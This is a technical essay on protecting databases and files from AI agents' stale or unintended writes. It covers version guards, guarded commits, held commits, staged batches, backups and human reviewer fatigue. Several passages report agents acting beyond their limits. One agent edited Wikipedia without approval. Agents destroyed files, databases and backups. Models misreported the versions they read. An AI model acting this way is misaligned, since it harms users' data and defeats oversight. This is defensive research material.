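*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares several ways of checking before a write. Its test system, ShiftGuard, inserts another user's change between an agent's read and its write. The 16 operations tested include publishing a catalogue entry, deleting an unused file and giving someone a new role. Each has a *safety condition*, a list of facts that must be true for the operation to be safe. For example, publishing a catalogue entry is safe only if the entry has passed validation and is not already public.

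The researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones. If an entry fails validation after the agent reads it, publishing it becomes unsafe. If somebody updates an audit note on the entry, its version number also goes up, but publishing remains safe. The table shows the results on PostgreSQL when the system forced the other user's change to happen between the agent's read and its attempt to publish.

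| Method | When it allows the write | Unsafe writes (of 3,520 trials) | Harmless changes blocked (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check | The safety condition was true just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Guard on any change | Nothing tracked in the database has changed since the read | 0% | 100% |
| Guard on the row's version | The row has the same version number as at the read | 0% | 80% |
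| Guard on the safety condition | The condition is true when tested inside the write | 0% | 0% |

These percentages depend on the mix of trials. Harmful changes made up 1,600 of the 3,520 trials, or 45.5%, and the separate check failed in all of them. 80% of the harmless changes altered the row, and the version guard blocked all of these. The experiment shows which kinds of change each method can handle, but not how often those changes occur in a real database.

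In another set of trials, other users' changes arrived at random times. The separate check then allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because it reread the data just before writing and left very little time for another change. Writing with no check was unsafe in as many as 66% of attempts. A separate check therefore removes most of the risk when it runs immediately before the write, but not when it runs before a long wait for approval. If a database supports testing inside the write, there is little reason to use a separate check instead. In the forced trials, the guard on the safety condition typically took 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for the separate check.

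The guard on the safety condition can miss hazards that its list of facts does not cover. In tests of five such hazards, with 20 trials of each, it allowed the unsafe write every time. In one, an approval had expired since the read. In another, something had started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The version guard and the guard on any change each stopped the three hazards that altered the row itself, but not the two that altered only other tables, which the counter for "any change" did not cover.

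Adding the missing fact to the list does not always solve the problem. The researchers added a check that nothing was using the file, and it worked when the new use was already on record. But when another program was recording a new use at the same moment, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because PostgreSQL had taken its snapshot of the other table before the new record was committed. Making both programs lock the file's row before doing anything else fixed this and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The fix works only if every program that can record a new use also locks the row first.

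Shared limits create a similar problem. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each check the budget, find one credit left and transfer one credit from different accounts. Both checks are correct when they run, but the team ends up spending 11 credits. A guard on either account's row would not detect the conflict, because the agents change different rows. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Systems that checked the budget first and wrote later let through about 80, while those that protected the budget until the write finished let through exactly 50.

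### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version guard needs an accurate record of which version the agent read. Some systems ask the model to include the version number in its proposal, but the model can get it wrong. Suppose the model reads version 17 of a row but puts 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then moves the row to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the write.

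ShiftGuard tested this with 3,456 proposals from three models. When the version guard relied on version numbers supplied by the models, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. Most came from Phi-4-mini, whose unsafe-write rate was 14.7%. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had seen. In a further test, Llama 3.2 3B's unsafe-write rate was 31.7%. When the software that had served the data kept the version number itself, the guard allowed no unsafe writes on the same proposals.

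All the models were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, and the largest had 31 billion parameters. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number much more reliably, with unsafe rates of at most 1.1%. Today's leading models would probably do at least as well. But the software already has the number, so asking any model to copy it adds risk for no benefit. For the same reason, the loading program should take the old values in the shop's change set from the database, not from the AI's proposal.

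### Guarded commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these protections in a design they call a *guarded commit*. It keeps approvals in a ledger, a record to which the system can add entries but whose existing entries it cannot change. Each entry includes the evidence the reviewer saw. A program called an adapter holds the credential for the final action and carries it out only if four conditions hold:

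1. **The approval covers the route taken.** A workflow can have several branches with different approval rules. If the shop requires a pharmacist to approve changes to medicines, a general approval does not release them.
2. **The rules are the same.** The reviewer or automatic rule made the decision under the policy version and ledger contents that the system fixed at the start.
3. **The content is the same.** The hash of what is about to run matches the hash in the approval. If the reviewer edited the proposal, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run.
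4. **Any substitute for a new human decision is valid.** The system can reuse an earlier decision only if the policy and the relevant facts match and the earlier reviewer's authority is still sufficient. It also writes a new record. If an automatic rule replaces the reviewer, the rule's own checks must pass.

If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the outside service fails after the approval is recorded, the adapter retries with a key derived from that record. A service that recognises such keys can then avoid carrying out the action twice.

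For a new human approval, none of the four conditions compares the current data with the data the reviewer saw. The design ensures that the approved content runs under the approved rules, but a supplier could still have changed a product since the review, so the shop would need to add a guard inside the write.

To test the design, the researchers replayed 271,035 recorded cases: 236,532 machine translations prepared for Wikipedia, 33,056 code changes by AI agents and 1,447 cases of AI writing suggestions. Of these, 252,386 included the final content, and the replay reproduced the recorded hash in every one. This is evidence that a team can store approvals in this form and later reconstruct what somebody approved.

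The replay also estimated how many reviews a team could avoid by reusing earlier decisions in matching cases. The estimates were 0.9% for code, 16.8% for translations and 72% for writing suggestions. But about 38% of the reused decisions on writing suggestions differed from what the person had decided. Another test let short translations skip review if they passed automatic checks. Roughly 63% of the additional translations that skipped review had a different outcome in the records. The ledger made these disagreements traceable to the rule, but they are still a reason not to treat one approval as permission for similar changes.

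The replay doesn't show that the design prevents bad changes. No agent tried to bypass the adapter, and the recordings contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers invented credentials to test that part. They tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflows and found no errors. They did not compare the design with an existing approval system. An approval can also meet all four conditions even if the reviewer was wrong to give it.

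### Blocking harmless changes

A strict guard can stop so many harmless changes that people start to work around it. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. If the customer's name changes while the refund awaits approval, the system only needs to refresh the name. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can go ahead unchanged. If the shop finds that the product was not defective after all, the agent has to reconsider. If the limit falls to £50 or somebody else pays the refund, the system must block the agent's refund.

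The researchers built a system that records the reasons for an action and rechecks those affected by an update. They compared it with simpler methods in 210,000 runs based on 15 kinds of update. A system with no check carried out all 126,000 actions that were no longer valid. A system that started again after any version change stopped these actions, but also sent all 84,000 harmless cases back for replanning. The researchers' system stopped every invalid action and let the harmless ones proceed. The researchers wrote both the reasons and the correct answers, so this result shows only that the method works when the list of reasons is complete. When they randomly removed the link to a critical fact in 5% of unsafe cases, the system let through about 5% of the unsafe actions.

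The shop has to make the same choice. Suppose a reviewer approves the change set on Monday and the gate runs it on Tuesday. Overnight, a supplier corrects the material of a jumper from wool to acrylic, but the approved text describes it as wool. The update statement above would still publish this text, because the jumper's category and old page text are unchanged. To catch the error, the statement would also have to compare the current material with the one the AI read. If the supplier had corrected the jumper's weight instead, and the text didn't mention weight, the approved change would still be right. A version guard would block the change in both cases.

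For example, 2,000 of the 40,000 products might change overnight, mostly because the shop keeps stock figures in the same rows. Perhaps only 20 of these changes would make the approved text wrong. A version guard would hold back all 2,000 lines, and at thirty seconds each, a reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to check them. A guard that tests every fact used in the texts would hold back only the 20, which would take ten minutes.

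The list of facts might be incomplete and catch only 15 of the 20 errors. The version guard would stop the other five, but the reviewer would have to read 1,985 more lines, which is about 3.3 hours of work for each additional error. That is too much for an error in a jumper's material but reasonable for a missing allergy warning. The shop could use the version guard for the 600 lines about food, medicines and age-restricted products, and the guard on specific facts for the rest. If 5% of the 600 products changed overnight, the reviewer would need 15 minutes to check those 30 products.

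A guard that blocks writes whenever any data has changed would be useless here, because a single sale anywhere in the shop would block the whole change set. If the gate wrote one product at a time, its own first write would block the other 39,999. Santos-Grueiro saw a small version of this problem when models grouped two approved writes to the same ticket. The first write raised the version number, which made the second write's approval stale. LangChain applied the second write anyway, whereas the added check refused it.

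The shop can also reduce stale approvals by running the change set soon after approval, or by preventing relevant changes in the meantime. Peng and Wu compared ways of handling the wait for approval. In their test, one transfer waited one second for approval while a competing transfer from the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers were also submitted. Locking everything kept the approval valid but held up all 16 unrelated transfers until the decision. Rechecking at the end let the unrelated transfers through, but the competing transfer used up the budget, so the approved one failed. Locking only the affected budget, or reserving the necessary amount, avoided both problems. The reservation also let the system refuse the competing transfer immediately, while the lock made it wait for the decision.

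Reservations suit budgets and stock, which people use up. They make less sense for product descriptions, because the shop wants suppliers to correct mistakes as soon as they find them. It is better to accept the correction and return the affected line for review.

The message about a blocked line also affects whether the agent tries the change again. ShiftGuard tested models on 1,839 blocked actions that were unsafe to repeat. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases. When it included the current data instead, this fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. For the jumper, the gate should report that the material is now acrylic. Any new text the agent writes then needs its own hash and approval.

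## Staged execution: holding back, small batches and undoing

A change set that has passed its audits and has a valid approval can still go wrong when it runs. Teams can limit the damage with three forms of staging, used alone or together.

With a *held commit*, a program makes the whole change in an open transaction, checks the result and only then makes it permanent. This catches side effects that nobody predicted. A dry run can catch them too, but a held commit checks the real run, which may behave differently from the dry run. With a *first batch*, the program makes the change permanent for a few records and then waits. This can reveal problems that start only after commit, such as a search service rejecting the new texts or customers complaining about them. A *tested way back* is a method the team has already tried for restoring the earlier state. It lets the team repair errors found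 later, but doesn't detect them.

### Held commits in a database

EffectMatch, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Approved Actions*, holds a commit until it has compared everything the change did with what somebody approved. In their main example, an agent has permission to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger that responds to the update by adding a notification, which nobody approved. The update itself succeeds, so a check of the invoice alone would find nothing wrong. EffectMatch handles the case in six steps:

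1. The application that manages the invoices, not the agent, states the approved result: one status change and nothing else. The approval works only once and only for the current state of the data.
2. EffectMatch looks for every route by which the agent's database account could make a lasting change. It must be able to record or block each one, or it refuses to start.
3. It runs the update in an open transaction. Its own triggers record every write to the tables it covers, including writes by other triggers.
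4. It makes the database run any checks and triggers that would otherwise wait until commit.
5. It compares the recorded writes with the approved ones, finds the extra notification and rolls back both writes. The invoice is still "pending".
6. It saves the decision in a log that other programs must read before they start work that depends on the payment.

The comparison is between list A, the approved changes, and list E, the changes the run made. A change made twice appears twice in E, so the duplicate counts as a difference.

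| Outcome | Condition | If the change is still on hold | If it has already taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and equal to A | EffectMatch commits it | Dependent work can continue |
| Diverged | E is complete but different from A | EffectMatch rolls it back | The change stays, and dependent work stops |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete | EffectMatch rolls it back | Dependent work stops until somebody finds out what happened |

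The invoice update diverged, because E contained the approved status change and a notification.

Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. Before each run, they worked out the correct result from the request, the starting data and the business rules. They then introduced one of four kinds of fault: a missing write, a repeated write, an altered value or a change to an extra field. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 9 ended in the correct state because repeating the write made no difference, and the other 39 ended in a wrong state. They ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong state and committed the 27 harmless ones. A simpler system, which discarded a run only if a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results and blocked 12 of the 27 harmless runs.

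A larger test covered 206 tasks, again with three runs each. EffectMatch saved all 618 correct runs, while the simpler system discarded 21 because a tool had reported an error, even though the run later recovered. When the researchers removed a write, running the tasks without checks saved 354 wrong results and the simpler system saved 138. When they repeated a write, each saved 138. EffectMatch saved none in either case. This test was easier to set up but less demanding, because the approved results were saved copies of earlier correct runs.

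The researchers inserted the faults themselves, so the tests show that the comparison works but don't measure how often agents cause hidden changes. They also supplied a correct list of approved changes. At the shop, that list would be the change set, so a run that made exactly those 40,000 changes would count as exact even though some of them were to the wrong garments.

A held commit would help the shop if a colleague had added the discount trigger after the dry run, too late for the audit to find it. The approved list would contain 40,000 product updates, but the recorded list would also contain 6,200 new campaign entries, so EffectMatch would roll everything back.

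Even when the trigger already exists, a reviewer may not have the information to foresee its effect. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical to a reviewer before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 of the proposals, refused 6 and referred 24 to a person, so it let through 8 harmful cases and held up 30 harmless ones. A better model with the same information could not have told the cases apart. Comparing the results after execution distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

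A held commit can make other users wait, as can a trial that ends in a rollback, and EffectMatch locks every table it covers until the transaction ends. Its checks are fast. In one PostgreSQL test, looking for uncovered routes raised the typical time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. But if a person took an hour to review the result, every order that needed to update those tables would wait for an hour. The person should therefore approve the expected result beforehand and let a program do the comparison inside the transaction.

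EffectMatch can also delay work unnecessarily. When its process crashed after saving a correct result but before recording the decision, dependent work stayed blocked in all 90 test runs until someone could resolve the problem. But the opposite default would let later programs build on a result that nobody had confirmed.

### Held changes to files

Zhong and colleagues built the file system YoloFS after studying reports of lost files. It holds an agent's changes without making other people wait. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent can keep working with its own version. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

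The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. For example, a code-formatting program also deleted documentation. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read in advance, and others were programs without readable source code. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not told to look for damage. Without YoloFS, it caused the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks.

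In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job:

- A deployment script copied the source files to a staging folder and deleted the originals.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones.
- A program for repairing settings reset two files.

YoloFS still held these changes, so the user could have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether users would. Someone who knows that an installation often changes settings might approve the second one just as the agent did. The projects also contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were much shorter than a real project would produce.

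When YoloFS held back its changes, Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks and needed the user's attention about half as often as it did without YoloFS, when it succeeded on 98%. But because YoloFS does not lock the original files, several agents can work on separate versions of the same files, which have to be reconciled with other tools.

A website that supports drafts can hold back changes in a similar way. The shop could save its 40,000 new texts as drafts, inspect some of the pages in a browser and then publish all the drafts. Customers could keep ordering in the meantime. The program that publishes the drafts would still need to check that the product data had not changed since the AI wrote the texts.

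### A small first batch

The shop could instead publish a random 1% of the change set, or 400 lines. Each of the 40 wrong lines has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all of them is about 0.99^40, or 67%. With a random 10%, or 4,000 lines, it is about 0.9^40, or 1.5%. Choosing four products from each of the 100 suppliers for the smaller batch would reduce the chance of missing every wrong garment from 67% to 41%, because the errors are all at one supplier.

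When a batch contains a wrong garment, working in small batches helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the next batch starts. Suppose each wrong page has a 10% chance per day of prompting a complaint that the shop recognises as reporting an error. The table gives the chance that the shop receives at least one such complaint.

| First batch | Chance of containing a wrong garment | Complaint within a day | Complaint within a week |
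|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines (1%) | 33% | 4% | 19% |
| 4,000 lines (10%) | 98.5% | 33% | 88% |

If the program starts the second batch after an hour, the first one offers almost no protection against this kind of error. The larger batch is much more likely to expose it, but on average four wrong garments go on sale, compared with fewer than one in the smaller batch. A common compromise is to start with 1% to catch immediate failures, such as pages that do not load, and then run 10% and wait a week.

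The shop could also read the same 400 lines before publishing them, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and expose no customers to mistakes. A first batch is therefore a poor substitute for a sample audit, but it can reveal problems that appear only once a change is live. For example, the search page might not handle the new category names, or customers who filter by size might no longer find a product.

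Splitting a change into batches also loses some of the protection of a single transaction. Each batch commits separately, so between batches the catalogue is partly old and partly new. If the shop is replacing "Clothing" with separate categories for adults and children, a customer who opens the children's category after the first batch will find only a few of the products. An invariant such as "every category on the menu has at least one product" may also fail until the last batch has run. Before choosing batches, the team has to check that the website works in this mixed state.

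### Bot trials on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has long used trials to test bots, which are programs that edit its live pages. Under the English edition's bot policy, the operator describes exactly what the bot will do, and other editors can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with experience running bots, then usually approves a short trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes. If problems arise, the group can order longer trials before deciding whether to approve the bot.

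Several of the rules make errors easier to notice and limit how many a bot can make. A bot on trial must run slowly enough for people to review its edits. Approved bots may generally make at most 20 edits a minute without explicit permission to go faster. At that speed, the shop's change set would take more than 33 hours. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and if that fails, an administrator can block the bot. An approval covers only the task in the request, so an operator usually needs a new approval to give the bot a different task.

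Some tasks need more than a trial. Wikipedia's bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots to correct spelling or grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which a correction would be wrong. Anyone creating pages on a large scale needs approval first, and the policy suggests creating them in small batches, or in a work area from which editors move each page after reviewing it. Bots with an administrator's powers can do more damage, so they should have a dry run without those powers if practical.

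The case of Anybot shows why Wikipedia is cautious about mass article creation. The bot created 4,092 articles on algae from a scientific database, and nearly all of them contained serious errors, according to The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. An attempt to repair the articles with another bot failed, and Wikipedia deleted 4,077 of them. A problem would have been about as easy to see in the first 50 articles as in 4,000, and would have taken much less work to repair.

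In early March 2026, an AI agent began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist and created several articles, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts. Wikipedia's approval system relies on operators to apply, and editors blocked the agent because it had no approval. According to Malwarebytes, the agent later wrote that it disliked the slow process. Wikipedia lets people edit without asking first, so it can only block such an agent after it has made edits. A company that controls its own database can refuse an agent's changes before they are made.

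### When the first batch is clean and the next one is not

Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, published a review of an outage that followed a successful first run of a deletion script (Atlassian, 2022). The company was using the script, an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, to delete an outdated app from its customers' sites. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products and their data. The script ran on 30 live sites first and removed only the app from each.

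The next run, on 5 April 2022, deleted 883 whole sites belonging to 775 customers. The list for the first run had contained app identifiers, but because of a misunderstanding between two teams, the second list contained site identifiers. The deletion service accepted both kinds without asking for confirmation. Colleagues who reviewed the script had checked which service it called and how, but not the identifiers. Testing in the staging environment could not have revealed the mistake, because those identifiers did not exist there.

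The first run tested the script but not the second list. A first batch is evidence about the remaining changes only if it comes from the same change set, so the shop should lock all 40,000 lines before it selects the first 400. If a supplier sends a new file halfway through, the new lines need their own first batch.

Smaller batches would have helped even with the wrong list, if someone had checked the sites between batches. For example, the script could have deleted ten sites, tried to open each one, and stopped when they failed to open. Automatic monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the run began. At a steady pace, the script would have deleted about 300 sites by then, and it ran for another 15 minutes. The company declared a major incident 16 minutes after the script finished.

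Even a batch from the right change set can miss an error if nothing triggers it. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage of its cloud services. On 29 May 2025, Google began a region-by-region release of new code for checking usage limits. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the release, but one did on 12 June, and the services started to fail. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the release to laying land mines across the regions. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of reports of problems with Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

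Waiting longer between regions would not have helped Google unless the policy change had come sooner. The remedy is to create the condition that triggers the fault while the batch is still small. If the shop has a winter sale that selects products by category, it should run that selection on the first 400 products and check which ones it picks. Otherwise, new categories that cause no trouble in October might put the wrong products on sale in December.

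### Stopping rules and slow harm

A *stopping rule* states in advance which results will prevent the next batch. Without one, a team that has already prepared the remaining 36,000 changes will be tempted to explain away a bad sign. The shop might use these rules:

- The program stops and undoes the batch if an invariant fails, the number of changed products is wrong, or an unlisted change appears.
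- One confirmed wrong value stops the next batch until somebody has found its cause and searched the whole change set for the same mistake.
- A clear rise in complaints, returns or failed searches stops the next batch until somebody has explained it.
- The next batch starts only after the full waiting time and a recorded decision to continue. Missing monitoring data counts as a failure.
- Any member of staff can stop the run.

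The rule about complaints can't replace the one about single errors. Suppose the 4,000 products in a batch usually attract 20 complaints a week, and the shop stops at 30. If complaints arrive independently, this would happen by chance in about 2% of normal weeks. Four wrong garments that lead to four extra complaints would raise the chance of stopping to only about 13%. Someone reading the complaints might spot the problem from the first one about a coat that was far too small.

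The waiting time should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. A page that fails to load shows up within minutes. A parent who orders a coat from the adult section may notice the mistake only when it arrives, and the shop may learn of it only when the parent returns the coat, perhaps three weeks later. In the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that give this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed. The share of late discoveries may be higher in practice, because people can't report damage they haven't found.

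When harm is slow to appear, the shop can look for an earlier sign by placing test orders, searching for typical products, or asking someone from each supplier to look at ten of the new pages. If nothing would reveal the harm early, the shop must either wait a long time or risk finding the error after the whole change set has run. In that case, it depends on being able to undo the change.

### A tested way back

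After commit, the simplest way to undo the shop's change is to write the old values back. The change set already contains them:

```sql
UPDATE products p
SET category = c.old_category, page_text = c.old_text
FROM proposed c
WHERE c.product_id = p.id
  AND p.category = c.new_category
  AND p.page_text = c.new_text;
```

As in the original update, the last two conditions skip any product that somebody has edited in the meantime, so the team has to decide on those products individually. If staff and suppliers edit 50 of the new texts a day, up to 700 products will need a decision after two weeks, which is nearly six hours of work at thirty seconds each.

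Wikipedia's editors have the same problem on a larger scale. A contributor to The Signpost (2026) found hundreds of articles that appeared to cite irrelevant medical papers, such as one on methanol poisoning in the article on the League of Nations. The contributor asked for a tool that could undo many edits at once and handle conflicts with later edits.

Writing back the old values may not remove side effects. The trigger that put 6,200 products in the discount campaign will run again when their categories change back, but it may not be written to take them out. The team should run the change and the undo statement on a full copy of the database, then compare every table, not only the product table, with its original state. Any remaining difference needs its own repair.

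The test also has to match the size of the change. Atlassian had practised restoring a single site, but not hundreds of sites with all their connected products. Its first method had about 70 steps and created new sites with new identifiers, so staff had to update the many records that contained the old ones. Some customers waited 14 days. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details, so Atlassian had difficulty telling them what had happened, and they could not ask for help in the usual way.

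A *soft delete* first marks a record as deleted and removes it later, which makes the deletion easier to undo. Atlassian's script had both a soft-delete mode and a permanent one, but it ran in the permanent one by mistake, according to TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022). The person or agent running the script should therefore not be able to choose the mode. In November, Atlassian (2022) announced a compulsory delay before a site is deleted and reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete anything.

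### Backups out of reach

If nobody has saved the old values, the team needs a backup stored where the command that destroys the data cannot reach it. A command can delete whatever its login has permission to delete, so a backup under the same login is exposed to the same mistake. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the deletion that destroyed the database also destroyed the backups.

A software project's version history can have the same weakness. Git, the most common tool for recording changes to code, keeps the history in a folder inside the project. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent with access to the project can delete or overwrite this folder. The history also leaves out files that the user has told Git to ignore, which often contain passwords or large amounts of data. A copy on another server helps only if the agent has no login that lets it overwrite the copy.

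The shop could keep a backup out of reach by storing it in a separate account with a different login. The backup program would have permission to add backups but not delete them. Some storage services also offer *immutable* backups, which nobody can alter or delete before a set date. Atlassian had immutable backups, and although recovery took up to two weeks, no customer lost more than five minutes of data.

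The shop also has to keep backups for longer than it might take to notice an error. If it keeps them for seven days and discovers the wrong garments after ten, every backup contains the new texts. To repair the product pages, it can restore a backup to a separate server and copy only the old categories and texts into the live database. It should not restore the whole database, because that would erase every order placed since the backup.

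### What cannot be staged or undone

Some effects can't be reversed by a rollback or a backup once they happen. If a trigger emails 6,200 customers about a mistaken discount, the shop can only send a correction. The best protection is to separate the message from the database change. The trigger can put the emails in a queue, and another program can send them after the batch has passed its checks. Until they are sent, the team can inspect the emails and cancel them.

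A payment is harder because the shop may not know whether it went through. In another version of the invoice example by Zhang and colleagues, the agent sends a payment request to an outside service, but the reply gets lost. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, and the supplier may never be paid if the agent assumes success. EffectMatch labels the outcome indeterminate and blocks both a repeat and any dependent work until somebody checks. It also requires a new approval to refund a mistaken payment, because the refund is a new payment with its own risks.

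Copies of web pages also spread beyond the shop. Search engines keep the text, and *caches*, which store copies of pages so that they load faster, may still show the old version after the shop has corrected it. The shop can clear its own cache and ask search engines to visit the page again, but it can't clear the copy in a customer's browser or correct a price comparison site that has already collected the wrong information. Keeping search engines away from the first batch would limit the spread, but would also keep the shop from learning how the new pages do in search results.

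The case for checking in advance is clearest when data could be disclosed. The shop can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it cannot change its customers' names and past orders. YoloFS can hold back an agent's writes, but undoing file changes does not help once the agent has read a secret. YoloFS therefore blocks access to files outside the project until the user gives permission, and refuses access if the user does not answer in time.

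## Human approval under time pressure and fatigue

Every gate described so far has a person who approves the change, and people often approve changes they should have stopped. They may have too little time to check, their attention may have faded after many similar requests, or the screen may not show what the change will do. At the shop, a reviewer might approve putting a child's coat in adult clothing because a sale starts at noon, because it is the 1,500th line of the day, or because the screen shows the new text without the photograph.

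The approval record looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who can't see the photograph won't benefit from extra time, and improving the screen won't help one who has stopped reading it.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test of how well people review an agent's commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which Claude Code asked them to approve commands as it worked. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

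Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, which replaces the person with an AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed about the same.

Tiredness can't be the main problem, because even the early testers missed about 83%. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but part of it may come from careless testers being more common in the later group, since people who click without reading get through more requests.

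The testers were also a weak backup for the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose database is at risk might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated also tend to be careful. Anthropic's account doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

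Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people reject 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The 39% suggests that people read plans before answering, since someone clicking by reflex would not reject so many. It does not show that they judge plans more accurately than single requests. If 3 of every 100 commands are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 3%, but so does a reviewer who refuses three harmless commands and approves all the bad ones. People also reject plans without finding an error, because they prefer a different approach. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which proposals were bad, as in the test with the planted command.

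Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

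### Too little time

The 1,053-tester study did not compare deadlines, so it can't show how much haste contributes. Experiments that vary the time limit involve other kinds of work.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. The participants answered alone, saw the answer of a program that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right about 63% of the time with two seconds of viewing and 68% with ten. With the program's help, those figures rose to 77.6% and 79.8%.

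People followed the program more when they had less time, which made up for most of the lost time. They switched their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones. When the program was wrong, many people abandoned a correct answer to agree with it. The shorter limit did not significantly increase this, but the program made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

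In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments an expert replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Under the time limit, these errors were larger but no more frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI.

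In these experiments, people receive the machine's advice after considering the question themselves. A reviewer at an approval gate instead judges the machine's own proposal, so relying on the machine means approving it. Haste also seems to increase missed errors more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0.

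However, a tight deadline is sometimes reasonable. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which software testers under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour.

Both effects matter for the shop's sample of 2,890 lines, which takes 24 hours to review at 30 seconds a line. At 20 seconds a line, the review takes about 16 hours, or two full working days without a break. If the faster reviewer notices only 80% of the wrong lines, the chance of missing all 40 errors rises from 5% to 9%. If the reviewer notices only 60%, the chance is 17%.

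The shop could instead keep the 24 hours and have the reviewer read about 4,300 lines at the faster pace. The reviewer would then find more errors than before, as long as the share of errors noticed stayed above two thirds of its earlier level. It probably would for spelling mistakes. But for the children's garments, the reviewer has to look up a size code in the supplier's list, and if there is no time for that, reading more lines won't help.

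### Worn attention

Evidence of approval fatigue outside experiments comes from programmers who review *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

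The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues argue that habit is the better explanation, because approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, and because the reviewers commented less. But better code also needs fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of the code's quality. The study is good evidence that reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less, but not that they let through more bad code.

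The typical time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog. If they are right, the reviewers may have been short of time as well as attention.

Many people respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Zhong and colleagues note that leaving the prompts on can mean hundreds of them in a session.

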